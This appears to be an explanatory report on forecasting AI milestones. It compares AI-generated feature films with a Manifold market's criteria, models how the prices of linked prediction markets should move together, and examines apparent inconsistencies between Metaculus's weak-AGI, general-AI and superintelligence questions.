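Reviews of *Sanxingdui* are better evidence. City News Service reports that some reviewers on Douban, a Chinese review site, praised its visuals and music but complained that characters' appearances changed, their lips did not match their words and the story was disjointed. The Guardian's reviewer found the script confusing and the characters' running unnaturally smooth, but thought the film was perhaps a little worse than many conventional action films, and not necessarily much worse.

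*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, an American science-fiction film directed by Zack London, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026. AI generated every image, but London says in CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* that about 31 people worked on the film, and he describes "a full team spending a year working 60-hour weeks". TheWrap's *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* puts the cast and crew at about two dozen, including a dozen voice actors. People wrote the script, directed, edited and made the music, according to a Czech television report, ČT24's *První celovečerní AI film v amerických kinech*. The academy that awards the Oscars ruled the film ineligible for the animation prize because its rules define animation as human work.

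The table compares the three films with one another and with the film market's criteria. The 107-minute length of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* comes from Sikdar's *Grimes Stars in Gods Don’t Give Gifts Trailer*.

| | *The House on the Borderland* | *Sanxingdui* | *Gods Don't Give Gifts* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour | One hobbyist | Nearly 100 people, over two years | About 31 people, one year |
| Length | 108 minutes | 100 minutes | 107 minutes |
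| Cost | About $5,146 for video, at one generator's price | Over 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) | Not known |
| What AI did | Storyboard, pictures, narration, music, most of the editing and checking | Pictures, voices, perhaps part of the script | Pictures |
| What people did | Chose the book, corrected the storyboard, wrote notes on each cut | Directed, designed, selected images, edited | Wrote, directed, acted the voices, made the music, edited |
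| Full-length film? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From a single prompt? | No | No | No |
| Comparable to a studio film? | No, according to its maker | Doubtful | Too early to say |

The hobbyist's film comes closest to meeting the prompt requirement, because AI did almost everything except criticise the result. But he still wrote hundreds of lines of criticism per cut, far more than the 20 seconds of prompting that one trader would allow. Even a trader who accepts very long prompts would struggle to count these notes as part of a prompt, because the hobbyist wrote them after watching the film.

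The two cinema films probably come closer to studio quality, but their crews made most of the decisions that the AI would have to make under the market's terms. London told CBS News that he had not just "clicked a button and out came a movie".

### Strong at software, weak at film

Language models had meanwhile become much better at software. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August, at 214 minutes. By May 2026 METR had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tasks can measure reliably.

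Many of the mistakes in the July experiment were in very small tasks. Fable 5 repeatedly made mistakes that a human editor would notice within a minute, such as trying to fill forty seconds of footage with thirty seconds of narration. An AI that can do 16 hours of programming might still fail at a film because a film takes far longer, but these mistakes don't seem to be due to length.

One likely reason is that software is easier to check. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a failed test usually helps a model find the fault. To check a film, the model has to watch and listen to it, which the models in the experiment did badly. Mathematics is also easier to check than film, since a model can check a proof step by step without seeing or hearing anything.

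A system this uneven might meet a weak definition of AGI, but it would not meet the AGI market's definition. The July experiment is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2026 were not AGI in the market's sense, but only weak evidence that a real AGI would be bad at making films.

### Better directors and better video models

On a more optimistic reading, the experiment exposed problems that AI companies have good reasons to fix whether or not they care about films. Poor timing, forgotten notes and confusion between models would cause trouble in almost any long project. The hobbyist expects all the problems to be fixed by the end of 2027. He bases this on measured trends in AI and on earlier weaknesses that have since disappeared.

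Even if he is right, the fixes might come only weeks before the film market's deadline. He also gave a looser forecast in reply to a viewer, saying that films that aren't obviously silly would be possible within two years, or by mid-2028. He said progress had been slower than he expected in January because the leading AI companies had stopped competing to have the best video generator.

Video models improved later in the year. The hobbyist had complained that Gemini Omni Flash could not extend its clips, which lasted at most 12 seconds. In late August, Google released version 1.1, which could extend a scene to 40 seconds, as 24tv.ua's *ИИ-режиссер в вашем кармане* reports. The new version took into account up to ten seconds of earlier footage, instead of one. That month, ByteDance also launched Seedance 2.5, which makes 30-second clips with sound and can extend them several times, according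 to Kobsik's (2026) *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio*.

Google released version 1.2 on 5 November. It can generate up to 15 seconds of video at a time, for seven cents a second. At that price, all the footage for the July film would cost about $3,600. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) also lists steadier faces, separate control over each speaker and fewer unwanted jump cuts. If these improvements work as well as Google claims, they address several of the hobbyist's complaints. Google admits that the model still has trouble with fast sports action, rapid script changes and complex physics.

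Longer clips are difficult because the model has to keep more frames consistent, and small errors accumulate. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*, written soon after Disney's deal with OpenAI, quoted the researcher Tianwei Yin. He expected systems to reach five minutes by the following year and an hour not long after. The new models' clips are still far shorter than five minutes, so his forecast looks optimistic, although film-makers can join clips together.

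AI-made films with human crews give a rough idea of what an AGI director could make with the same video models, since a good crew can already plan a story, remember its notes and notice when a face changes. *Sanxingdui* is a discouraging example, because viewers complained about its faces and lip movements even though nearly 100 people had examined and reworked it for over two years. But the crew may have caused some of its faults. The producers reportedly assembled AI-generated sequences first and built a story around them, according to a People's Daily editorial relayed by Freedom Bunker.

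*The Cully Hill Boys*, a 110-minute action comedy from the start-up Higgsfield AI, had similar problems with its images. Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) reports that the film took four weeks to make and cost $2 million, half of it spent on AI. Semafor thought the film's greatest strength was its script, which a human screenwriter wrote. But some images were obviously AI-generated, and one character hardly reacted to a violent beating.

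Smaller projects give some reason for optimism. One viewer of the July film preferred a series of 20-minute anime episodes that a man had made with Seedance 2.0, and thought the extra human guidance explained the difference. The hobbyist was not sure, because Seedance is also a better and more expensive video model than the one he mostly used. The makers of the film *Dreams of Violets* claim in their own press release, Morningstar's *Dreams of Violets to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, that one of them essentially made it alone over two months of evenings, for $2,000. The Tribeca film festival accepted it, but that does not make it comparable to a big-budget film.

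Unlike a human crew, an AGI might be able to improve the video models instead of just working around their faults.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that the video models of late 2027 will be good enough for an expert crew to make a studio-quality film. If AGI arrives in time to use those models, she might give it the same 60% chance of making the film with them. If she also thinks AGI could improve inadequate models enough in half of the remaining cases, the total rises to 80% (0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40). That leaves exceptions in one case in five, which is about the minimum consistent with the early 2025 prices. If AGI arrives in the autumn of 2027, her estimate should be closer to 60%, because it would have little time to improve anything.

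## How far one milestone should move another: film, computer games and the economy in 2028

Scott Alexander also opened Manifold markets on other things AI might do by 2028, including playing unfamiliar computer games as well as a person and visibly changing the American economy. Fast progress in AI would make both of these and the film more likely. If AI passed the games test tomorrow, a forecaster should become more confident about the film, but she could not work out how much more from the prices of the games and film markets.

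### Three milestones for 2028

The table gives prices and numbers of traders on 10 June 2026, from Manifold's *Markets by Scott Alexander*.

| Market | What has to happen | Price | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | An AI makes a film roughly as good as a studio's from a prompt | 32% | 4,463 |
| Games | An AI plays most computer games as well as a human newcomer, without practising | 43% | 553 |
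| Economy | US GDP, GDP per person, unemployment or productivity breaks visibly from its trend, and most economists attribute this directly to AI | 42% | 618 |

Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer…* allows programmers days, not months, to connect the AI to a game such as a shooter or a flight simulator. The AI must then play at least as well as an amateur who is also new to the game, though it may improve up to about ten times more slowly. It must succeed at more than half of the games.

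Traders disagree about whether the AI has to play in real time. A shooter is much easier for an AI that can stop to think between frames. They also disagree about what the programmers may build, since software that gives the AI a list of its enemies' positions means it doesn't have to find them on the screen. Still, the games test is closer than the film to what most people mean by general intelligence. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports that the computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues argue that people's ability to pick up an unfamiliar game may reveal a key element of human intelligence.

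For the economy, Manifold's *By 2028, will there be a visible break in trend line…* requires a change "clearly larger than ordinary year-to-year variation". Alexander will resolve it based on his impression of what most economists think. A slump caused by an AI bubble bursting does not count. One trader called the question as good a definition of AGI as any, but AGI could exist for a year or two before it changed the national statistics.

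The games price on Manifold has fallen steadily, from 65% at the end of January 2025 to 57% that December, 51% on 8 March 2026 and 47% on 19 April. The film price also fell over the whole period, but from mid-April to 10 June it rose from 26% to 32% while the games price fell from 47% to 43%. Traders evidently do not treat the two markets as measures of the same thing, although the games market has only 553 traders, so a few large bets could have caused its latest fall.

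### Same prices, different beliefs

Another of Alexander's games markets, which stood at 65% in June, allows the AI to train first by playing against itself. An AI that can pass without practice should also pass with it, so by the implication rule this market's price must be at least 43%, the price of the no-practice market. The rule doesn't link the games markets to the film market, because an AI could plausibly manage either task without the other.

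Suppose Ruth and Omar both accept a 32% chance for the film and 43% for games. Ruth thinks the two are unrelated, so when the games market resolves yes, she leaves the film at 32%. Omar thinks any AI able to make the film could also play the games, so in his view the film market can resolve yes only if the games market does. If games resolves yes, he raises the film to 0.32/0.43, or 74%. If games resolves no, he lowers the film to zero.

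Ruth and Omar are both consistent. Their prices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 32% that both events happen, which includes Ruth's 14% and Omar's 32%. They could not discover their disagreement by comparing prices, and neither could profit from the other by trading in the two markets today. They would start to disagree about the film's price once the games market resolved.

### A model with one shared cause

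Most people's beliefs probably lie between Ruth's and Omar's. A simple way to describe them is to suppose that AI progress up to 2028 will be either fast or slow, and that the pace affects every milestone. All the inputs here are invented, but they reproduce the two prices.

| | Chance | Film | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Slow progress | 70% | 16% | 23% |
| Overall | | 32% | 43% |

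Once we know the pace, we assume that the film and the games have nothing more to do with each other. The chance of both is then

0.30 × 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.16 × 0.23 ≈ 0.21,

compared with 14% if the two were independent. A yes on games raises the chance that progress is fast from 30% to 63%, and this lifts the film from 32% to about 50%. A no lowers the chance of fast progress to 5% and the film to about 19%.

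The strength of the link depends on three numbers. Let p be the chance of fast progress, and let the "gap" for a milestone be its chance under fast progress minus its chance under slow progress. Then

P(film and games) − P(film)P(games) = p(1 − p) × film gap × games gap.

Here the right-hand side is 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.54 × 0.67, or 7.6 percentage points. The next table varies the inputs while keeping the film at about 32% and games at about 43%.

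| Chance of fast progress | Film: fast / slow | Games: fast / slow | Film after yes on games | Film after no on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% / 16% | 90% / 23% | 50% | 19% |
| 20% | 76% / 21% | 95% / 30% | 45% | 22% |
| 50% | 59% / 5% | 77% / 9% | 53% | 16% |
| 30% | 51% / 24% | 90% / 23% | 41% | 25% |
| 30% | 51% / 24% | 67% / 33% | 37% | 29% |

The chance of fast progress, which people argue about most, makes little difference. Raising it from 20% to 50% changes the film's chance after a yes on games by only eight points. The gaps between each milestone's chances in a fast world and a slow one matter much more. Halving the film's gap cuts the rise in the film's chance from 18 points to 9, and halving both gaps cuts it to 5. A forecaster deciding how far games should move her film forecast should therefore ask how much worse the film's chances would be in a slow world than in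 a fast one.

Anything that affects only the film tends to shrink the gap between its chances under fast and slow progress. Suppose the film also needs a company willing to pay for it, and the chance of finding one is 50% whether progress is fast or slow. To keep the film's overall chance at 32%, suppose that if a company pays, the film has an 85% chance under fast progress and 55% under slow progress. Including the possibility that no company pays halves these to 42.5% and 27.5%, a gap of only 15 points. A yes on games then raises the film's chance from 32% to just 37%, and a no lowers it to 28%.

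News about funding, by contrast, would mainly move the film forecast. If a company committed to making the film tomorrow, the film's probability would jump to 64% and the probability for games would stay at 43%. OpenAI's closure of Sora was news of this kind, since it gave traders a reason to sell on the film market but hardly any to sell on the games market.

Two milestones can also share a cause unrelated to AI. Alexander created both markets and will normally judge both, so a lenient verdict on games would be some evidence that he will be lenient about the film. Omar and Ruth should then both raise their film forecasts a little, even if they learned nothing about AI.

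### Why the economy is a weaker link

The economy market, at 42%, is hard to fit to the model. If only fast progress could cause a visible break by 2028, the chance of fast progress would have to be at least 42%. With fast progress at 30%, slow progress must supply at least 12 of the 42 points, which requires at least a 17% chance that slow progress causes a break. If fast progress causes one only 60% of the time, that minimum rises to 34%. A yes on games would then raise the economy forecast from 42% to 50%, less than half the rise in the film forecast.

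Economists do not expect slow AI progress to affect the economy much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Respondents forecast the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimated the chance of each scenario. This is a shared-cause model with three paces instead of two. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

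Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the economists' median forecasts for annual productivity growth in 2030 as 2% under slow progress, 2.5% under moderate and 3.2% under rapid, compared with 1.94% in 2025. Even 3.2% might be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year, and the market's deadline is earlier than 2030. Manifold's 42% therefore looks high against these forecasts, unless its traders expect Alexander to accept a fairly small break.

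Karger and colleagues also separated disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about the economic effects of AI at a given level of capability. The second accounted for most of the experts' disagreement about the long run. If a similar uncertainty applies to 2028, the economy depends heavily on things like adoption and regulation, which have little to do with films or games. This supports giving the economy a small gap in the model, but only indirectly, because people can disagree with each other about adoption while each feels quite sure.

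### A real price for many events together

Manifold does have one market on a combination of economic outcomes. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the American economy would still be normal on 14 February 2029. He listed 17 conditions with wide limits, such as unemployment no higher than 18% and GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level. DeBoer would lose if any one condition failed.

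On 23 February, Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave a 61% chance that all 17 conditions would hold. Two weeks later, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"…* gave each condition a separate chance of between 71% and 92%. If the conditions were independent, deBoer's chance of winning would be the product of these 17 probabilities, only 8%. The highest chance consistent with them is 71%, the probability of the least likely condition. The 61% is close to this maximum, as if traders expected the conditions to hold or fail together.

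A shared cause could explain these prices, but so could mispricing. One trader thought almost none of the conditions had more than a one in a thousand chance of failing. If he is right, the prices of 87–92% are too low. They could easily stay too low, because the market has 65 traders and correcting a price means tying up 90 mana for three years to earn 10. Suppose only the two lowest prices are right, 71% for no occupation losing half its jobs and 78% for moderate productivity growth, and the other 15 conditions are certain. Even if those two conditions are independent, the chance that both hold is 55%, not far below 61%. So we can infer a strong link between the conditions only if we trust all of the prices.

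### Markets that let traders bet on the link

Ruth and Omar could settle their disagreement if Manifold ran one market with four outcomes: both milestones, the film only, games only, or neither. In the first shared-cause model, these would cost 21, 11, 22 and 46 cents per dollar of payout. Anyone could use these prices to work out how far a yes on games should move the film's probability. But the number of outcomes doubles with every question added, so ten questions need 1,024 outcomes and deBoer's 17 conditions need 131,072. Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, call it infeasible to list every outcome for more than a few events.

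A conditional market is simpler. Traders bet on the film question and get their stakes back if the games question resolves no. Omar would buy at any price below 74% and Ruth would sell at any price above 32%, so they would trade immediately. But each pair of milestones needs its own market and traders, and ten milestones make 45 pairs. Few people would want to tie up mana in a market that will probably refund it.

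In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way around the shortage of traders. A computer program stores the probabilities of all the combinations and will trade on any of them, so nobody has to wait for a partner. A trader changes a probability she disagrees with, and the program pays her according to how much her change improved the forecast.

Suppose the film's chance if games resolves yes is 50%, and Omar raises it to 60%. Under the logarithmic version of the rule, with a scale of 100 mana, he gains 100 × ln(0.60/0.50), or about 18 mana, if both milestones happen. If AI masters the games but not the film, he loses 100 × ln(0.50/0.40), or about 22 mana. If games resolves no, he neither gains nor loses. The bet is worth making if he believes the chance is 60%, since his expected profit is then about 2 mana if games resolves yes, or about 0.9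 mana after including the 57% chance that it resolves no.

His bet also raises the film's overall price from 32% to about 37%, because the film has become more likely in 43% of cases. The price of games doesn't change. Hanson showed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) that under any scoring rule other than the logarithmic one, a bet conditional on games would also change the price of games. When the games question resolves, the program updates the film's price immediately, without waiting for anyone to trade.

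Later versions avoid storing every combination by using a Bayesian network, a diagram that connects each event only to those directly related to it. The two-speed model is a small Bayesian network that needs 35 numbers for 17 milestones: the chance of fast progress, and two chances for each milestone. In *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Laskey, Sun and colleagues describe methods that can handle thousands of related events and let traders build the network themselves.

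IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, funded one such market and was due to fund another. According to Hanson, Twardy and colleagues' slides, *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2016), the first, DAGGRE, covered foreign affairs from September 2011 to May 2013. It had about 100 questions, about 300 users a month, and $3,000 a month to pay them. Its successor, SciCast, was to cover science and technology, with ten times as many users and questions and no pay.

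Computing power is only part of the reason such markets are rare. According to *We can do low treewidth combinatorial prediction markets*, a post on Hanson's blog, an ordinary laptop could update a network of a thousand questions in a fraction of a second, but only if the links were sparse, and people's best estimates would not fit such a network. The operator also has to cover the program's losses, and Hanson warned that traders could exploit errors in its calculations to take money from it repeatedly. Users also have to understand what they are editing. Most people can say whether they think AI will make a good film, but far fewer have a considered view on its chances of doing so if it masters computer games while the economy stays on trend.

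### Betting on the pace itself

A LessWrong forum user called tailcalled proposed letting people bet directly on the shared cause, the pace of AI progress. No official table records that pace, so *Latent variables for prediction markets* treats it as a latent variable, something people cannot observe but can estimate from its effects. The market pays out according to those effects, so nobody has to decide whether progress was "really" fast.

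The post gives the example of AI learning to program better than people. Four markets might forecast when AI will beat the best humans on a benchmark, when it will win a programming contest, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson will declare that it has overtaken people, and when the number of human software engineers will have halved. If the average forecasts are five years apart, the events might arrive in a strict sequence, five years apart, or in almost any order, because each forecast is uncertain by decades. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, but beating the benchmark is a useful warning of the later events only in the first.

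In the two-speed version, a trader who thought fast progress more likely could raise the chance of it from 30% to 40%, which would also raise the film's chance from 32% to 38% and that of games from 43% to 50%. The program would then reward her according to how much her change had raised the probability of the combination of outcomes that occurred. On the same scale of 100 mana, she would gain 24 if both milestones happened, gain 3 if only games did, lose 5 if only the film did, and lose 14 if neither did. Another trader, who knew about video models but had no opinion on the pace, could instead change the film's chance under fast progress. The working demonstration on which the post is based uses a continuous scale instead of two speeds, and each milestone becomes steadily more or less likely along it.

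Such a market needs at least three milestones. With only the film and games, traders could agree on the chance of every combination and still disagree about which milestone followed the pace more closely. In the two-speed model, adding a third milestone, such as the economy, usually resolves that disagreement. Three questions have eight combinations of answers, which give seven independent probabilities because all eight must sum to one, and the model has seven inputs. More milestones would make the meaning of "fast" depend less on any one of them.

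*Latent variables for prediction markets* offered up to $10,000 to help get the idea built. One commenter, apparently a Manifold developer, was extremely sceptical that it would improve on a few ordinary and conditional markets. He also pointed out that traders would need a way to sell their positions early and an interface they could understand. In a later review, tailcalled was "somewhat less excited" about the proposal, mainly because of doubts about the value of eliciting forecasts at all. The objection about the interface seems the strongest, since a bet on a quantity that can't be observed directly is even harder for a casual trader to understand than a conditional bet.

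### Choosing milestones that would change people's minds

Traders have limited time, so it matters which milestones they spend it on. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the questions about AI whose answers would be most informative. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change the estimate. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 precise questions.

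Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that each question would resolve yes, and the chance of extinction if it did and if it did not. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her estimate of extinction risk. A question scores low if the event would change her estimate a lot but will almost certainly never happen, or if the event is likely but would not change her estimate.

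In the first shared-cause model, games has a 43% chance of resolving yes, which would raise the film forecast by 18 points, and a 57% chance of resolving no, which would lower it by 13. On average, the answer moves the film forecast up or down by about 15 points. If we measure uncertainty about the film by multiplying the chance that it happens by the chance that it doesn't, the uncertainty starts at 0.32 × 0.68, or 0.218, and averages 0.195 after games resolves, a reduction of about 11%. McCaslin and colleagues also report a percentage of uncertainty removed, and note that there are several formulas for the value of information.

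They compared 13 questions from their interviews with the 10 AI questions that had the most forecasters on two popular websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all 10. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). Among those that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

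The best question for 2030 removed 3.55% of the uncertainty about extinction. It asks whether AI systems will do serious harm through administration in some country, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keeping 5% of adults from voting in a national election. The best popular question removed 0.28%. A bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a machine will pass the Turing test, by conversing like a person, removed 0.27%, and a question about machines matching human intelligence removed 0.14%.

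Eight people is a very small sample, and all of them were fairly sceptical about the danger. The experts, who were mostly much more worried, tended to prefer questions about whether researchers had managed to make AI safe. Each superforecaster spent at most a minute on each question, often estimating a tiny probability many decades ahead. A few high-scoring questions also account for much of the averages, since the second-best question for 2030 scored less than half as much as the best. The study measured how far people expected to change their minds, which may differ from how far they do when the answers are known in 2030.

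The popular questions were also at a disadvantage because nobody had chosen them to predict extinction. People may want to know who wins the Kurzweil bet for its own sake. A question that is useless for predicting extinction might still be very useful for predicting AGI, so the factor of nine does not apply to the film or games. But there too, a question's popularity is poor evidence of how much people would learn from its answer.

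The film market has eight times as many traders as the games market, probably because a film is easier to picture and more fun to argue about. It deserves some of this attention in the first shared-cause model, where a good AI film would raise the chance that progress is fast from 30% to 65%, and the lack of one would lower it to 13%. In the second version, the film also depends on finding a company to pay for it, so success would raise the chance only to 40%, and failure would lower it only to 25%. If the games market resolved no, the chance of fast progress would fall to 5% in either version.

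## Metaculus's questions on weak AGI, general AI and the time between them

Manifold's AGI market depends on someone's judgement that a machine can do any intellectual task. Metaculus defines AGI with short lists of tests, so a forecast of AGI there is a forecast that one system will pass every test on a list. One question uses a list for "weakly general" AI, another uses a harder list for "general" AI, and a third is about the time between weak AGI and superintelligence. The three median forecasts have looked inconsistent for years.

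### Two lists of tests

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted by Anthony (2020), contains the easier list. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened seven months later and contains the harder one.

| Question | Test | Best systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Arguably able |
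| Weak AGI | Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Able |
| Weak AGI | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's maths section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Able to get the score, but probably trained on too many exams |
| Weak AGI | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No general system has shown this |
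| General AI | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No accepted pass |
| General AI | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
| General AI | Average 90% on a set of questions about many academic subjects | Almost certainly able |
| General AI | Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS collection, counting only one answer to each | Probably able, but rarely tested |

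In a Turing test, judges talk with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask questions chosen to expose the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The cat wouldn't fit in the basket because it was too small", where common sense shows that "it" means the basket.

Each question requires a single system to pass every test on its list. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the original version of the weak question, requires a "unified" system that could, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or report its progress in the Atari game. The general question, as quoted in notes by Andy Matuschak, has the same clause but refers to the model car instead of the game. A chatbot attached to a separate program that only plays Atari therefore wouldn't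 qualify.

However, nobody has to run the tests in public. Under the original rules, it is enough for a system's developers to make a "confident credible statement" that it can pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The question then resolves to the date when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which may be long before the vote, so a question settled in 2027 could resolve to a date in 2026.

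The general AI question's criteria have become slightly easier to meet. They once required at least 75% in every academic subject as well as the 90% average, but the version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* copied in March 2026 omits the 75% minimum.

### The tests that remain

AI may already be able to pass three of the four weak AGI tests. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026), an AI-generated news report, relays a claim by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, that only the Atari game is left. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. These are three different models, but a model of late 2026 should be able to do anything its predecessors could.

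Mollick's claim about the Turing test is the most open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a LessWrong post, called the test the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge can expose a commercial chatbot by asking how to make a chemical weapon, since it will politely decline, so a company might have to build a version that pretends to be human. The SAT criterion has a different problem, which is that a model trained on much of the public internet has probably seen more than nine SAT exams, and its developers may not want to reveal what was in the data.

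*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for AI because the player must do many things right, such as fetching a key and carrying it to a door, before scoring any points. A program that learns from its score therefore gets almost no feedback. Carlson (2026) notes in *TopoExplore* that DQN, a program that had learned to play many other Atari games well, scored nothing on this one.

A later program, Go-Explore, records the places it has reached and returns to them to explore further. Carlson let it explore the game for 60 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 278 hours of play, nearly three times the weak question's limit. Go-Explore also jumped straight back to saved positions and used facts about the game its programmers had supplied, so it was not learning from the screen and standard controls alone.

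*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) describes Wayfarer, a program that invents its own skills, each lasting many steps, and learns when to use them. Lintunen and Machado claim the best results on ten of the hardest Atari games among programs that learn from one running copy of a game, with some of the largest gains on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Still, Wayfarer can't take the SAT, and a program trained to score points has little reason to look for all 24 rooms of the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, because a player can pass the level after visiting only 15.

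General models are better placed to satisfy the "unified" clause, and they have begun to finish long games. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports success in a game that usually takes a person many hours. This is only indirect evidence about *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires well-timed jumps. But in November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus's *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was 29 April 2026, even though that question allows less than half an hour of learning instead of 100 hours.

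The game may therefore be delaying the weak AGI question's resolution mainly because no AI company has bothered to try it.

Such a delay can be long even if the technology is ready. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that some system will be able to pass all four tests by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that, if one can, someone will have demonstrated or claimed it by then. Her probability that the question resolves yes by that date is 0.90 × 0.50, or 45%, so her median falls in 2028 or later. She might still think that AI will be able to do most office work by 2027.

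The robot task is probably the hardest requirement on the general AI list. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, already averaged 88.7% on the academic questions, and AI models have become much better at programming since then. The robot has to assemble a model car from hundreds of small parts, and an AI that could do every desk job would still fail to meet the question's criteria if it couldn't do this.

### A gap that looked too short

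*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a LessWrong post, describes an apparent contradiction between Metaculus forecasts. At the time, the median date was 14 April 2026 for weak AGI and 26 January 2031 for general AI, about 57 months later. But the median on the question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, posted by casens (2021), was only 25.82 months.

A comment quoted in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a post about the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a similar pattern, with an 11-year wait between weak and general AI, then superintelligence about 10 months after the first AGI. Someone replied that people had pointed out the inconsistency at least twice before, and that it "still hasn't corrected itself".

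The LessWrong post's author checked that the gap question used the same definition of strong AI as the general question, but was unsure about its definition of weak AGI. However, the gap question's title refers to the first *superintelligent* AI, which Metaculus has elsewhere defined as an AI that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, or can learn to within a week. If the gap question uses this stricter definition, the wait should be longer than the wait for general AI, which makes the 26 months even harder to reconcile with the 57.

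### Why medians cannot be subtracted

The numbers need not conflict even if the definitions match. Suppose a forecaster considers three histories equally likely.

| | Weak AGI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year |
| Second history | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| Third history | 2033 | 2034 | 1 year |
| Median | 2027 | 2032 | 1 year |
| Mean | 2028.7 | 2031 | 2.3 years |

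Her median dates are five years apart, but her median gap is one year. Both median dates happen to come from the second history, the only one with a long gap. The difference between the mean dates always equals the mean gap, which isn't true of medians. Here the mean dates are 2028.7 and 2031, so the mean gap is 2.3 years.

The third history is plausible. If weak AGI came as late as 2033 because nobody had tried the Atari game, general AI could follow soon afterwards, since the rest of the technology would have kept improving.

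A gap of 10 months is possible even when the medians are 11 years apart. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI starts to improve itself as soon as weak AGI arrives and reaches superintelligence within months, and that otherwise general AI takes until 2040. If weak AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2026 or 2030 in either case, the median for general AI falls between 2030 and 2040, while half of the gaps are very short. People who expect either a sudden take-off or slow progress could consistently give such answers.

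The forecasts for the gap are very spread out. On 4 July 2025 the Metaculus median was 29.9 months, with a quarter of the probability below 8.15 months and a quarter above 120 months, including 12.1% above 600 months (fifty years). Even if we put all the probability in each range at the range's lower end, the mean is 98 months, more than three times the median.

Some sets of medians and quartiles would still be impossible. On 26 October 2026 Metaculus gave a 75% chance of weak AGI by 1 November 2029 and a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow weak AGI within 28.1 months. The chance that both are true must be at least 25% (75 + 50 − 100), and if both are true, superintelligence would arrive by early March 2032. If superintelligence requires general AI, general AI must also have at least a 25% chance of arriving by then. Metaculus gave it more than 50%, so the forecasts easily pass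 this check.

### Different people, old forecasts and weak incentives

Readers of the LessWrong post offered several other explanations, including that different people answer each question. In October 2026, about 1,800 people had answered the weak AGI question and 1,900 the general AI question, but only 357 had answered the gap question. Those 357 may be unusually interested in superintelligence and expect it sooner than other forecasters do.

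Metaculus has separate questions on the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent AI and to a superintelligent "oracle", a system that only answers questions. A superintelligent AI could presumably answer questions too, so the oracle should arrive no later. In late October 2025 the median forecasts were in the right order, at 22.4 months for the oracle and about 33 for the superintelligent AI. But the upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle and 135 for the superintelligent AI, which breaks the implication rule. The most likely reason is that the groups of forecasters differ, since about 240 people had answered the oracle question and 332 the other.

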